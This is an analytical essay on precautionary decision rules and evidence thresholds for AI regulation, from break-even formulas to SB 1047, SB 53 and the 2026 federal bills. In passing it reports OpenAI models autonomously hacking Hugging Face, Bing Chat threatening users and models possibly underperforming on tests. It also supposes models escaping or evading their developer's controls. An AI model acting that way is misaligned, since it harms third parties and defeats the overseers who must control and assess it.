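Suppose a hazard is real with probability p and will cause a loss L if it is. A precaution costs C either way and prevents a fraction e of the loss. On average it saves p × e × L, so it is worth taking when

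p × e × L > C

The lowest probability that justifies the precaution is therefore

p* = C ÷ (e × L)

Suppose engineers suspect a software flaw that would make all forty chlorine plants leak at once, causing $500 million in harm. For $2 million, the plants could install devices that keep a valve shut until a person approves opening it, which would prevent 80 percent of the harm. The devices are worth installing if the probability of the flaw is above 2 ÷ (0.8 × 500), or 0.5 percent. A regulator who refused to act until the flaw was more likely than not would be requiring more than 100 times that probability.

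Banning the agents would prevent all of the harm, but if the ban cost $300 million in lost production, its break-even probability would be 60 percent. A suspicion that easily justifies the devices could therefore be far too weak to justify the ban.

The formula needs a value for p, and probability estimates for unprecedented failures are unreliable. But a regulator often only needs to know whether p is above or below the break-even point. If one engineer puts the chance of a flaw at 2 percent and another at 20 percent, both should want the devices but not the ban.

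### Waiting for a warning

Regulators can also hold off and act only if a warning appears. Suppose the precaution prevents the whole loss as long as it comes in time. If the hazard isn't real, waiting costs nothing. If it is real, harm strikes before any warning with probability h, and the loss is L. Otherwise the warning comes first and the regulator pays C at that point. Waiting is cheaper on average when

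p × [h × L + (1 − h) × C] < C

With p at 5 percent, C at 1 and L at 100, acting now passes the break-even test, since p is five times the 1 percent required. Waiting is still the better choice if the left side, 0.05 × (99h + 1), is less than 1. That requires h to be below about 19 percent, which means a warning would come first more than about four times in five.

| Chance that the hazard is real | Waiting is better if h is below |
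|---|---|
| 2% | 49% |
| 5% | 19% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 20% | 4% |
| 50% | 1% |

People who agree about p can therefore still disagree about whether to act, because some expect a warning first and others don't. With AI-assisted fraud, a warning will probably come first, since thousands of small cases precede any enormous one. But if forty plants share a software update, the first failure may affect all of them.

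A warning only helps if somebody acts on it. Britain introduced its first asbestos dust rules 33 years after Lucy Deane's report. In the formula, h is the chance that harm arrives before the authorities *respond*, so a government that tends to ignore warnings has less reason to wait for one before acting.

The formula also gives the value of monitoring. In the example, if h is 30 percent, the best choice is to act now, at a cost of 1. If better monitoring cut h to 10 percent, the regulator could wait at an average cost of about 0.55, so it should be willing to spend up to about 0.45 on the monitoring.

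### Choices that are hard to undo

The example so far assumes that acting after a warning is as effective as acting now. That was not true of CFCs, which stayed in the air for decades after production ended. Published model weights pose the same problem because nobody can recall them. If a late response leaves a tenth of the harm unavoidable, the limit on h falls from 19 to 10 percent. If it leaves a quarter unavoidable, waiting is worse than acting now even when a warning is certain to come first.

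Economists have a more general way to value choices that can be reversed. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a wilderness when its value is uncertain and development is permanent. They argued that a society that expects to learn more should place extra value on preservation, because preserving the land now leaves both choices open later. They called this extra value the quasi-option value.

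A worked example comes from Treich (2000), in *Décision séquentielle et Principe de Précaution*. A project, such as a dam, costs 500 and brings in 200 immediately. Later it will be worth either another 1,000 or nothing, with equal probability, and future amounts count for 10 percent less per period. Building now is worth

−500 + 200 + (½ × 1,000) ÷ 1.1 = 154.5

That is positive, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would approve the dam. But the society could wait, find out which case it is in, and build only in the good one:

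½ × (1,000 − 500) ÷ 1.1 = 227.3

Waiting is worth about 73 more, even though it gives up the immediate 200. The advantage would disappear if nobody expected to learn anything, or if the society could undo the dam and get its money back.

Here waiting means not building, so option value favours caution about new projects. It can also count against a rule, because the costs of a policy may be irreversible too, as the OECD points out. If a government makes companies buy specialised equipment and the hazard turns out to be imaginary, the money can't be recovered. Option value favours whichever choice is easier to undo, which for AI may be a temporary limit on a model or a release to a small group of users.

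Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, found that expecting science to improve justifies more caution in the meantime only under a restrictive condition. In their model, a society consumes a possibly toxic good in two periods, and the harm depends on the accumulated total, as with CFCs or asbestos dust. Researchers learn more between the periods. This gives people a reason to postpone sacrifices until they know whether they are necessary. But it also makes their future exposure less predictable, since they will adjust it to whatever they learn, and cautious people prepare for that by cutting back now.

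Which effect is stronger depends on people's preferences. Risk aversion measures how much they dislike a gamble, and prudence measures how much more they save when their future becomes less certain. Expected learning leads to earlier prevention only if prudence is more than twice risk aversion. For a standard family of preferences, that means relative risk aversion must be below 1, but many climate economists assume a value above 1. People with a value above 1 should cut back less now if they expect the science to improve. This result concerns only the adjustment for expected learning, and the break-even formula may justify substantial prevention without that adjustment. Still, Gollier and Treich concluded that the popular idea that more uncertainty calls for more flexibility has a weak economic basis.

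### Two wordings and a dilemma

Lawmakers and treaty negotiators usually invoke the precautionary principle rather than a formula. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* quotes the two most cited versions. One, Principle 15 of the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration, states that when there are threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures".

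Under the Rio principle, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures, but people can still dispute which measures are cost-effective. In 1974, the principle would have ruled out the objection from CFC producers that nobody had measured any loss of ozone. It would have supported replacing the propellants in spray cans, which was cheap, but it would not have settled what to do about refrigerators, where CFCs had no cheap substitute. If we extend the principle to AI, the developer of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) could not refuse to filter dangerous biology answers merely because no attack had happened. The principle would not settle whether to delay the whole model, because people dispute whether a delay would be cost-effective.

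About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote a stronger version at the Wingspread conference in 1998. Under their version, people *should* take precautions when an activity raises threats of harm to health or the environment, even if cause and effect are "not fully established scientifically". Whoever proposes the activity bears the burden of proof. Decisions must be open and democratic, and must consider alternatives, including not going ahead.

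Under the Wingspread Statement, the 1974 warning would have called for immediate action, and CFC producers would have had to show that their gases were safe for the ozone layer. But the rule would not have stopped CFCs in 1930, when nobody had imagined the threat, and it would probably have favoured them over the poisonous refrigerants they replaced. The rule is difficult to apply to AI because any threat of harm triggers it, however small. A chatbot that gives medical advice raises a threat of harm to health, and so does almost any general-purpose model.

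The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and other critics argue that the principle is either trivial or incoherent. Steel calls this the dilemma objection in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. Weak versions like Rio are true but trivial, because no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions. Strong versions are incoherent, because precautions carry risks of their own. An overnight ban on CFCs in 1974 would have brought back poisonous refrigerants or spoiled food. Withholding an AI model might delay a medical treatment. A rule that forbids anything with a plausible serious danger would therefore forbid both releasing the model and withholding it.

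The Rio Declaration's precautionary principle is less trivial than critics claim. It would have been a useful reply to Robert Kehoe, who defended leaded petrol in 1925 by demanding proof of an actual hazard.

The charge that precaution is incoherent is harder to answer. One reply is that precaution always concerns the danger at hand, so a surgeon who prescribes antibiotics is being cautious about infection and need not consider resistant bacteria. Steel rejects this because it gives no reason for ignoring a known harm. Requiring a minimum level of evidence doesn't solve the problem either, since the harms of a precaution may meet that requirement too.

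### Preparing for the worst case

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner limits precaution to cases that suit maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. As a general rule, maximin is far too cautious. If one option yields 7 or 6 and another yields 15 or 5, maximin requires choosing the first, even if the chance of getting the 5 is only 1 in 100.

Maximin is flawed because it treats the hazard as certain. In terms of the break-even formula, the worst outcome of a precaution that prevents the whole loss is paying C, and the worst outcome of doing nothing is losing L, so maximin takes the precaution whenever C is less than L. A related rule, minimax regret, picks the option with the smallest worst-case regret. A needless precaution brings a regret of C, and neglecting a necessary one brings L − C, so this rule takes the precaution whenever C is less than half of L,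 as if the odds of the hazard were even.

Gardiner allows maximin only under four conditions, adapted from the philosopher John Rawls:

- Knowledge of how likely the outcomes are is impossible or very insecure.
- The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

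CFCs in spray cans met these conditions fairly well in 1974. The forecasts were unreliable, laboratory chemistry made the threat credible, and giving up one kind of hair spray was no great sacrifice. Most people would find tens of thousands of extra skin cancers a year unacceptable. CFCs in refrigerators did not meet the second condition, because people cared a great deal about keeping food cold without a toxic gas in the kitchen.

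Frontier AI models raise the same problem on a larger scale. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, Tokson (2024) argues that AI is a prime case for maximin, partly because many AI researchers put the chance of human extinction or something comparable at 10 percent or more. If that figure is reliable enough to use, the break-even formula justifies strong action without maximin. If it isn't, Gardiner's first condition holds, but his second still fails for anyone who expects large benefits from AI. Tokson accepts that regulation might be unjustified if the lost benefits outweighed the harms.

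Steel argues more broadly that Gardiner's conditions describe decisions so easy that many rules would give the same answer, so they offer little guidance when a precaution requires a large sacrifice. That leaves Gardiner's version close to the trivial side of Sunstein's dilemma.

### Proportionality

Steel's version of the precautionary principle starts from the constraint that uncertainty should not be a reason for inaction against serious threats. Each application then sets how much evidence is required, how bad the harm must be, and which precaution follows. Two proportionality tests govern how these are combined. *Consistency* requires that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution not also recommend against it. *Efficiency* requires choosing the less costly of the precautions that pass.

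His example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. If every version of the precautionary principle that recommends a pre-emptive war also recommends against it, then the principle can't justify the war.

Suppose the version of the precautionary principle applied to CFCs had called for restrictions when laboratory evidence supported a mechanism for serious, lasting harm. It could consistently have recommended changing the propellant in spray cans, because nobody had comparable evidence against the substitutes. An immediate ban on all uses would have been inconsistent, because the evidence against using ammonia in homes instead was at least as good. The principle could have supported a gradual phase-out, which is roughly what governments eventually did.

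A rule to "ban anything that might possibly cause a catastrophe" is inconsistent when applied to a frontier AI model, because the ban might possibly cause one too, for example by delaying a vaccine. A version that demands more evidence could require filters and monitoring when controlled trials can't rule out that a model helps novices make weapons. This version is consistent, because no trial suggests that the filters might cause mass deaths. A year-long pause is harder to judge. People have died because of past delays in approving drugs, but no comparable evidence shows which treatments a particular model would produce.

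This answers the charge of incoherence but gives up some certainty. Analysts still choose the evidence standard, and two careful analysts could choose different standards and reach opposite conclusions about a pause. The consistency test does require them to apply their standard to the harms of the precaution as well.

### Ruin

The strictest modern version applies to far fewer cases. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, reserve precaution for *ruin*, meaning harm that is global and permanent, such as human extinction. They would use ordinary cost-benefit analysis for other dangers. Where ruin is possible, they want the activity stopped unless its proponents can show with near-certainty that it is safe.

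One argument for precaution is that small risks add up when they are repeated. A gamble with a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin looks acceptable once, but a society that takes it 10,000 times has a 63 percent chance of ruin, and after 50,000 times the chance is above 99 percent. This calculation assumes that the risk stays the same each time. If the first gamble carries a 1 percent risk and each later one carries half the risk of the one before, the total risk never reaches 2 percent.

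They also argue that permanent harm is an infinite loss. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite and exceeds any finite benefit, so the activity is never justified under the formula.

The restriction to global harm has some surprising results. Taleb and colleagues leave small-scale nuclear power to ordinary risk management because an accident does local damage and the risks are well studied. They want severe limits on genetically modified crops, which can spread and interbreed irreversibly. CFCs are a borderline case. Gas from a single spray can mixes into the whole atmosphere, so the harm is global, but the ozone layer is recovering. By the same reasoning, an AI model resembles the crops if its weights are published or it can escape its developer's servers. Otherwise, it resembles a small nuclear reactor.

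Taleb and colleagues treat some risks as practically zero, such as the natural variations that the Earth has survived for billions of years, but a new technology has no such record. They also reject past experience as evidence against ruin, so it is hard to see how a developer could ever satisfy them. Not developing a technology may also carry some chance of ruin. If AI has even a slight chance of preventing a pandemic that would end humanity, both developing it and abstaining have infinite expected losses, and their argument gives no reason to prefer either.

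### When a tiny probability outweighs everything

Very large finite losses cause a milder form of the same problem. Suppose we value each of 8 billion lives at $10 million, which makes human extinction a loss of $80 quadrillion. A measure that costs $1 billion and removes the risk entirely would then break even if the probability of extinction were 1 in 80 million. Nobody can distinguish that probability from zero, so anyone who can describe a route to extinction can justify spending the billion, and someone else can probably justify spending it on the opposite policy.

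Economists met this problem in climate policy, where Weitzman (2009) proved the dismal theorem in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*. Suppose each step towards catastrophe doubles the loss. If each step is also a third as likely as the one before, the steps add less and less to the expected loss, and the total is finite. If each step is half as likely, every step adds the same amount and the total grows without limit.

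Weitzman argued that the second pattern can arise from ordinary ignorance. Analysts estimate how the climate responds to carbon dioxide from limited data, and once they allow for errors in their estimates, extreme outcomes become much more likely than a bell curve would suggest. Past experience can't correct this because it includes almost no extreme events. From 22 studies he drew a 5 percent chance of more than 10°C of warming within about two centuries and a 1 percent chance of more than 20°C, numbers he called "unbelievably crude". To keep the expected loss finite, he had to put a finite value on the survival of civilization, and the answer depended heavily on that value.

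Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that the theorem needs strong assumptions. He simplified it to two numbers. One, α, measures how steeply suffering rises as people lose everything, and the other, k, measures how quickly the probability of such losses falls away. The expected loss is finite when

k + 2 > α

With α at 2.5 and k at 1.5 it is finite, and with α at 3.5 and k at 1 it is infinite. A fat tail alone therefore does not make it infinite. Nordhaus found that the tail of past collapses in consumption was not fat enough for the theorem to apply, and he used evidence about ancient climates to limit how much warming is plausible.

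He also objected in principle to treating losses as unlimited. If deflecting an asteroid would cost $10 trillion, someone who regards extinction as infinitely bad should pay even if the chance of a collision were one in a number with a million zeros. Societies accept tiny risks when removing them would be ruinously expensive. The theorem also leaves out policies. If nothing could stop the worst asteroid, e would be zero, so its size would be irrelevant to any decision.

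The objection to infinite values seems right, and Weitzman himself needed a finite value to get an answer. The evidence about tails applies less well to AI. Records of ancient climates help limit estimates of how far the climate can change, but there is no comparable record for AI, and past economic collapses are weak evidence about a failure without precedent.

Nordhaus offers a more practical test, which is to check whether a rule keeps changing as rarer events are included. A city might ban building within 100 metres of a fault after considering every earthquake likely to happen once a century. It can then include rarer earthquakes and recalculate the distance. If the distance settles, the rarest events have little effect on the rule. If it keeps growing to 200, 400 and 1,000 metres, the rule depends mainly on the rarest events. An AI regulator could do the same by recalculating with all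 scenarios more likely than 1 in 1,000, then 1 in 10,000, and so on. A safeguard that is justified at every cutoff has much better support than one that is justified only when the most far-fetched scenarios are included.

### Who has to prove what

When nobody can prove anything, the outcome depends on who had to. The rules differ a great deal on this:

| Rule | Who has to show what |
|---|---|
| Break-even formula | Nobody by default; the regulator estimates p, e, L and C |
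| Rio | Supporters of a measure show a serious threat and a cost-effective response; opponents can't rely on uncertainty alone |
| Wingspread | The developer shows that the activity is safe, to a standard left open |
| Gardiner's maximin | Supporters of a precaution show that all four conditions hold |
| Steel | Supporters show that the threat meets the chosen standard and that the precaution's own harms do not |
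| Taleb and colleagues | Where harm could be global and permanent, the developer shows safety with near-certainty |

Weitzman would require analysts who leave out the extreme tail to explain why. Nordhaus thought this claim needed qualification.

Putting the burden of proof on developers has precedent. Kaminski points out that American regulators of medicines and nuclear reactors ban products until they seem safe enough. Because "safe enough" falls short of certainty, such a system can still approve products. Requiring approval also gives companies a reason to run tests, whereas presuming a product safe until somebody proves otherwise gives them a reason to avoid looking for problems.

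A regulator can also build caution into the measurements. Toxicologists usually divide the dose that seems safe in animals by 100 before applying it to people, and change the factor when better data arrive. AI evaluators could similarly assume that a model is somewhat more capable than its test score, since testers may have missed something or the model may have underperformed.

### What slowing AI would cost

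The cost C includes whatever people lose by going without a product or getting it later. Carpenter and colleagues list faster drug discovery among AI's potential benefits but give no figures, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose AI will eventually help medicine save 500,000 lives a year. A one-year pause in frontier development would delay this by a year, and about 500,000 people would die who would otherwise have been saved. If the pause prevented 5 percent of the risk of human extinction, it would break even at an extinction risk of 500,000 ÷ (0.05 × 8 billion), or about 0.13 percent. If it prevented only 1 percent of the risk, perhaps because developers in other countries carried on, it would break even at about 0.63 percent.

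In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median extinction estimate was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among strong forecasters. Both estimates are above the lower break-even point, but only the experts' is above the higher one. So both groups could favor a pause that works well but disagree about one that barely works. Counting future generations would greatly lower both break-even points.

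Ignoring the lost treatments would make any pause look harmless, and the people who died waiting for them would be as hard to identify as those who died before the FDA approved timolol. But a forecast of future cures is also a claim about something that hasn't happened, and it deserves the same scrutiny as a forecast of catastrophe. The amount of delay also depends on the precaution. Filters on a few dangerous topics in biology would delay hardly any medicine, and a pause that exempted specialised drug-discovery systems would delay less than one that covered everything.

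## Evidence thresholds: how much proof AI rules should require

Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe differ so much that the same pause in AI development can look worthwhile to one expert and reckless to another. Lawmakers have mostly avoided those estimates and argued about the simpler question of whether anybody has enough evidence to justify a rule at all. That argument became public in 2024 over a California bill, SB 1047.

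### SB 1047 and the missing catastrophe

SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm, such as cyberattacks on infrastructure causing $500 million in damage. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, found the bill reasonable overall and suggested only minor changes.

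Zoe Lofgren, who represents part of Silicon Valley in Congress, opposed the bill. In a letter that Casper and colleagues quote, she and several other California representatives told Governor Gavin Newsom that there was "little scientific evidence of harm" of the kind the bill aimed to prevent. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and asked for an approach "based on empirical evidence and science". But in the same message he agreed that the state could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe, and he also objected that the bill picked out models by their size and ignored how people used them.

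Lofgren was right that no AI model had caused mass casualties. But ChatGPT was less than two years old, and two years without such an event are consistent, at the 95 percent level, with an annual risk as high as 78 percent. The letter's better argument was about unintended consequences for American competitiveness, since a rule that does more economic damage needs a more probable hazard to justify it. But the loss of competitiveness was also a forecast rather than an observed harm.

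People who asked for evidence in 2024 meant different things by it. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and sixteen other researchers, argued that year that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal" policy. This threshold rises with the burden of the rule, as it does in the break-even formula, but it leaves out the size of the harm. A rule that costs ten times as much as another but guards against a harm a hundred times as large needs only a tenth of the probability to break even.

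Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted no departure from existing regulation until people understand the marginal risks of AI "relative to existing computer systems". This threshold doesn't depend on how burdensome a rule is, so, read literally, it would block a reporting requirement as well as a ban. Demands for proof also extend beyond catastrophic risks. Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford centre on geopolitics, has said that there hasn't been "massive evidence" of discrimination by AI, although such harm is already happening and often goes unrecorded.

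Casper and colleagues fairly object that nobody could tell when the standard in the Bommasani article had been met. The article set four milestones: a taxonomy of risks, research on the marginal risk of each, a taxonomy of policies, and a blueprint matching policies to circumstances. The MIT AI Risk Repository had arguably reached the first before the article came out. When a threshold has no stated endpoint, people can keep moving it, as Robert Kehoe did for decades with his demand for an "actual hazard" from leaded petrol.

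### Is the evidence a fair sample?

In their main reply, published in February 2025, Casper and colleagues argue that what researchers know about AI's dangers is skewed, so a government that waits for evidence will neglect some dangers far more than others. They give several reasons, some stronger than others.

Companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft announced Bing Chat, a web assistant that sometimes turned aggressive and threatened its users. Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on the cause, and had no commercial reason to. Selective disclosure is the strongest part of the argument, because outsiders can't reconstruct that kind of information. It is less clear whether the omissions make AI look safer or more dangerous. A company can gain from looking alarmingly powerful, and Anthropic did publish the trials in which Claude Opus 4 improved people's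 weapon plans. A sceptic can therefore accept that disclosure is selective and still doubt that the unpublished evidence is worse than the published evidence. Settling that question would require access to the unpublished evidence.

Some harms are also hard to measure. Developers can train a language model not to insult an ethnic group and easily check the result, but researchers have found that models with this training still associate different groups with different words and concepts, which is much harder to detect. A 2024 review also found that many benchmarks for harmlessness mostly reflected a model's general capability. The strongest counterargument is that benefits are hard to measure too. Nobody has a good count of the hours AI has saved or the illnesses it has helped to catch. Poor measurement makes estimates of both harms and benefits less certain, and on its own it gives no reason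 to think that the unmeasured harms are larger than the unmeasured benefits.

Failures without precedent leave no data until they happen. Casper and colleagues use the Challenger accident as an example. But NASA already knew about the burned O-rings, so the accident shows managers discounting evidence they had. The example supports counting near misses and engineering analysis as evidence, but it is weaker support for acting with no evidence at all. Narayanan and Kapoor would go further and object that if a lack of data exempted a risk from the usual standard, every imaginable disaster would be exempt.

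Casper and colleagues also doubt that AI researchers notice the right problems. The field is mostly male and English-speaking, and its work on fairness has concentrated on Western concerns such as race and gender, while India has 22 official languages, a history of caste and more religious conflict. That is a good reason to fund research in more places, but it matters less for a danger like a pandemic, which would hit the researchers' own countries too. They also cite a study of 100 influential machine-learning papers from 2008 to 2019, in which values related to performance vastly outnumbered those related to ethics or users' rights. It wouldn't be surprising for a paper about a better image classifier to focus on accuracy, and the sample ends before most research on AI safety began.

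The last premise is that the industry shapes the research. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the twenty organizations with the most papers at NeurIPS, the field's largest conference, in 2023. An earlier study found that a large majority of academic computer scientists had at some point taken money from big technology companies or worked for them. This problem is serious, but it was worse in lead research, where industry paid for every study of the additive for about forty years. Several governments now run AI institutes that do their own tests, and anyone can put questions to a public chatbot.

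### The tobacco comparison

Casper and colleagues accuse industries of having a "Deny and Delay Playbook". In the disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, companies called for more research mainly to put off regulation. The paper prints three unattributed passages that are hard to tell apart and invites the reader to guess the speakers. In one, a cancer doctor tells Congress in 1965 that it should take no action on tobacco without reasonably positive evidence. Another comes from Lofgren's letter, and the third is from a 1990 paper by Fred Singer against action on climate change.

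The trick is effective, but it shows only that people use the same words in good causes and bad ones. Someone who demanded better evidence before the 1976 swine flu vaccination, or before the warning labels on saccharin, would have sounded just like the tobacco doctor but would have been right. The tobacco cases were also chosen for how they turned out.

A more important difference is that people who doubted the case against cigarettes in 1965 were disputing very strong evidence. The US Surgeon General had announced the year before that smoking causes lung cancer in men. Lofgren was pointing to a lack of evidence, and nobody disputes that AI had caused no mass casualties by 2024. The tobacco comparison works better for harms that researchers have documented, such as discrimination, than for catastrophes. It also works for the question of who should do the research. S. J. Green, who had run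 research at British American Tobacco and helped with its campaign of delay, later turned against the company and wrote that a demand for scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay".

Casper and colleagues' sharper criticism of the 2024 Bommasani article is that it did not disclose the industry positions of five of its seventeen signatories. The five included Meta's vice president of AI research and co-founders of the AI companies Databricks and Together.ai. In October 2024 the group added a note that some members had unlisted affiliations, but it did not name the companies. The criticism is fair, because readers of an explicitly political article should have had that information. It has no bearing on whether the argument was sound, and it does not involve the other twelve signatories. Some people who want stricter rules have careers and funding that depend on the danger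 being real, and the same standard of disclosure should apply to them.

### How far apart the two camps still are

In July 2025 the same seventeen researchers and three others published a considerably revised position. They warned that people had at times used "evidence-based policy" as cover for inaction, citing tobacco and fossil fuels. They argued that governments should act even when evidence is thin, because policy can help produce it faster. This time they listed their outside roles, including part-time work at Meta and the chairmanship of Databricks.

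Most of their recommendations were about producing evidence. They wanted governments to encourage both developers and outsiders to test models before release, and to require large companies to tell the public more about their safety practices. They also wanted better monitoring of harm after release, and legal protection for independent researchers. A researcher who tests whether a model's safeguards can be broken usually violates the company's terms of service and risks a ban or a lawsuit.

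That is very close to what Casper and colleagues want. They separate process rules, about how developers work, from substantive rules, about what developers may do. They argue that thin evidence is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, but concede that it can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone substantive ones. Bommasani and Casper both contributed to the first *International AI Safety Report*.

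The remaining disagreements are mostly about degree:

| Question | Bommasani's group, 2025 | Casper and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Governments should encourage it | Governments can require it, including by outsiders |
| Deciding whom to cover by training compute | A poor proxy that rules should never rely on absolutely | Good enough for process rules until agencies can test models well |
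| Cost of paperwork | Duties must stay proportionate | Negligible beside the risks |
| Marginal risk | The main focus for evidence | Useful, but a forecast of it will always be partly speculative |

It is disputed how much of a burden paperwork requirements would be. Casper and colleagues argue that requiring a developer to register a model by mistake does trivial harm, and they are right. They spend less time on whether fifteen such duties together would favour companies that can afford compliance departments. They reply that the largest developers have already promised to do most of this voluntarily. That is reassuring about those developers, but it doesn't address the burden on small ones.

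Casado's view is now the furthest from the others. Anyone who opposes new rules until the marginal risk is clear has to explain how it will become clear when the companies hold much of the data. Casado could answer that outsiders have run useful experiments without any new law, such as the RAND exercise on biological attack plans. But these experiments can't show how many users ask a model for help with a weapon, or how often its safeguards fail.

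### Marginal risk with nothing to compare

Marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond what already exists, is often the right thing to ask about. A chatbot that recites a textbook adds little danger if the textbook is in every library. Considering marginal risk can also help in choosing a remedy. Bommasani's group points to stricter checks at companies that sell biological materials. These would hinder attackers whether or not they use AI, so the case for them doesn't depend on how much danger AI adds.

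But the question needs a baseline, and a case from July 2026 barely has one. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a startup whose platform many developers use to share AI models. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes the hack as inadvertent and autonomous, meaning that nobody intended it and the models did it themselves.

Marginal risk is the risk AI adds to a baseline, and the baseline depends on how an analyst describes the event. If the event was a break-in at a software company, the baseline is very high, because human hackers break into companies every day and one more break-in makes hardly any difference. If it was a break-in that no person ordered, the baseline is zero and all of the risk is marginal. Both descriptions are accurate, so an analyst can get almost any answer by choosing between them.

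Human hacking is a sensible baseline for flaws that a software patch would close, because the patch stops both human and AI intruders. Prison sentences and sanctions deter people but have no effect on a model, although they may make its developer more careful. Where security relies on deterrence, there is therefore no earlier tool to compare with, and the analyst must estimate an absolute risk with no track record. Requiring proof of marginal risk in those cases means requiring proof of the risk itself, and before the first incident that proof could come only from tests and theory.

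The baseline can also rise with each release. Suppose each new model makes a certain attack 20 percent more likely to succeed than the previous model did. Every developer can truthfully say that its product adds only a little to what is already on the market, yet after ten models the attack is about six times as likely to succeed. Measuring every model against a fixed baseline, such as what people could do with the internet and no AI, avoids this problem.

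### What California passed in the end

After the veto, Newsom asked three academics to lead a group on frontier AI: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Their final report came out in June 2025. They kept the governor's word "evidence" but widened it to include modelling, simulations, adversarial tests and lessons from other industries, as well as observed harm. They pointed out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage. By this reasoning, a bill need not wait for casualties. Nuclear weapons are an easier case than AI, however, because their physics is settled and there is no settled theory of how AI fails.

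They recommended transparency, outside assessment, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting incidents. SB 53, which Newsom signed that September, adopted much of this. It has neither SB 1047's ban on releasing unreasonably risky models nor its mandatory audits, and most of its definitions of an incident require harm to have already occurred. Anthropic wrote in its endorsement that the bill's requirements would formalize practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed.

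No AI catastrophe happened between the veto and the signature. Some evidence had improved, including the trials behind Anthropic's precautions for Opus 4, but the larger change was in what the law required of companies. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of state bills up to June 2026, found the same pattern across states, where the most demanding versions failed and modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. One explanation is that rules that cost companies less need less proof, as they should. Another is that companies fight expensive rules harder, whatever the evidence. The state bills can't be used to tell these explanations apart, because the cheap rules were also the ones companies could accept.

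### Two federal bills, two standards of proof

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft federal law on advanced AI. According to LawAI, a legal research group, Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democrat who would back a bill overriding state AI laws. Trahan cited evidence of what a model could do, writing that the announcement of the cyber capabilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model, motivated her to support it.

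Their revised bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), followed on 23 July with five original co-sponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The same day, other lawmakers from both parties, citing the Hugging Face hack, introduced a bill to let the Department of Homeland Security shut down systems it considers capable of catastrophic harm.

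The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Its harm threshold matches California's, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of such harm. The risk must therefore exist now or soon, but the deaths could be a year away. A model that could give terrorists decisive help with a pathogen would qualify on the day of its release.

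The definition also accounts for marginal risk, but only in part. Help with a weapon counts if it is "not publicly available", and information doesn't count if people can find it in similar form somewhere other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model such as the one behind a chatbot). The last condition limits the creeping baseline, because a developer can't excuse a dangerous answer by pointing to a rival's chatbot. For a model that evades its developer's control, the definition requires no comparison with existing tools, which seems right for a capability without a predecessor. The weapons clause will cause more trouble, because a model that patiently corrects a novice's mistakes may use only public facts, and lawyers could dispute whether that is public information or new assistance.

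The proof required depends on the type of order. The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, even before the department has done a technical assessment, but it lapses after 45 days at most. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office stresses that the Secretary bears the burden of justifying the order at a hearing. But the Secretary may choose the hearing officer, so a developer has to go to the federal courts in Washington for a fully independent judge.

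On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Its thresholds of harm are nearly the same, and it differs mostly in who must be convinced, and when. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

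| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can block a model | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal court, at Commerce's request |
| Proof needed at the start | A preliminary determination | A detailed case that persuades the judge |
| During the dispute | The model can be off the market | The model stays available unless the court acts |
| Outside evaluators | Commerce licenses them and can revoke the licence | They register and certify themselves |
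| Weight of harm from blocking | No separate test | The court must consider it |

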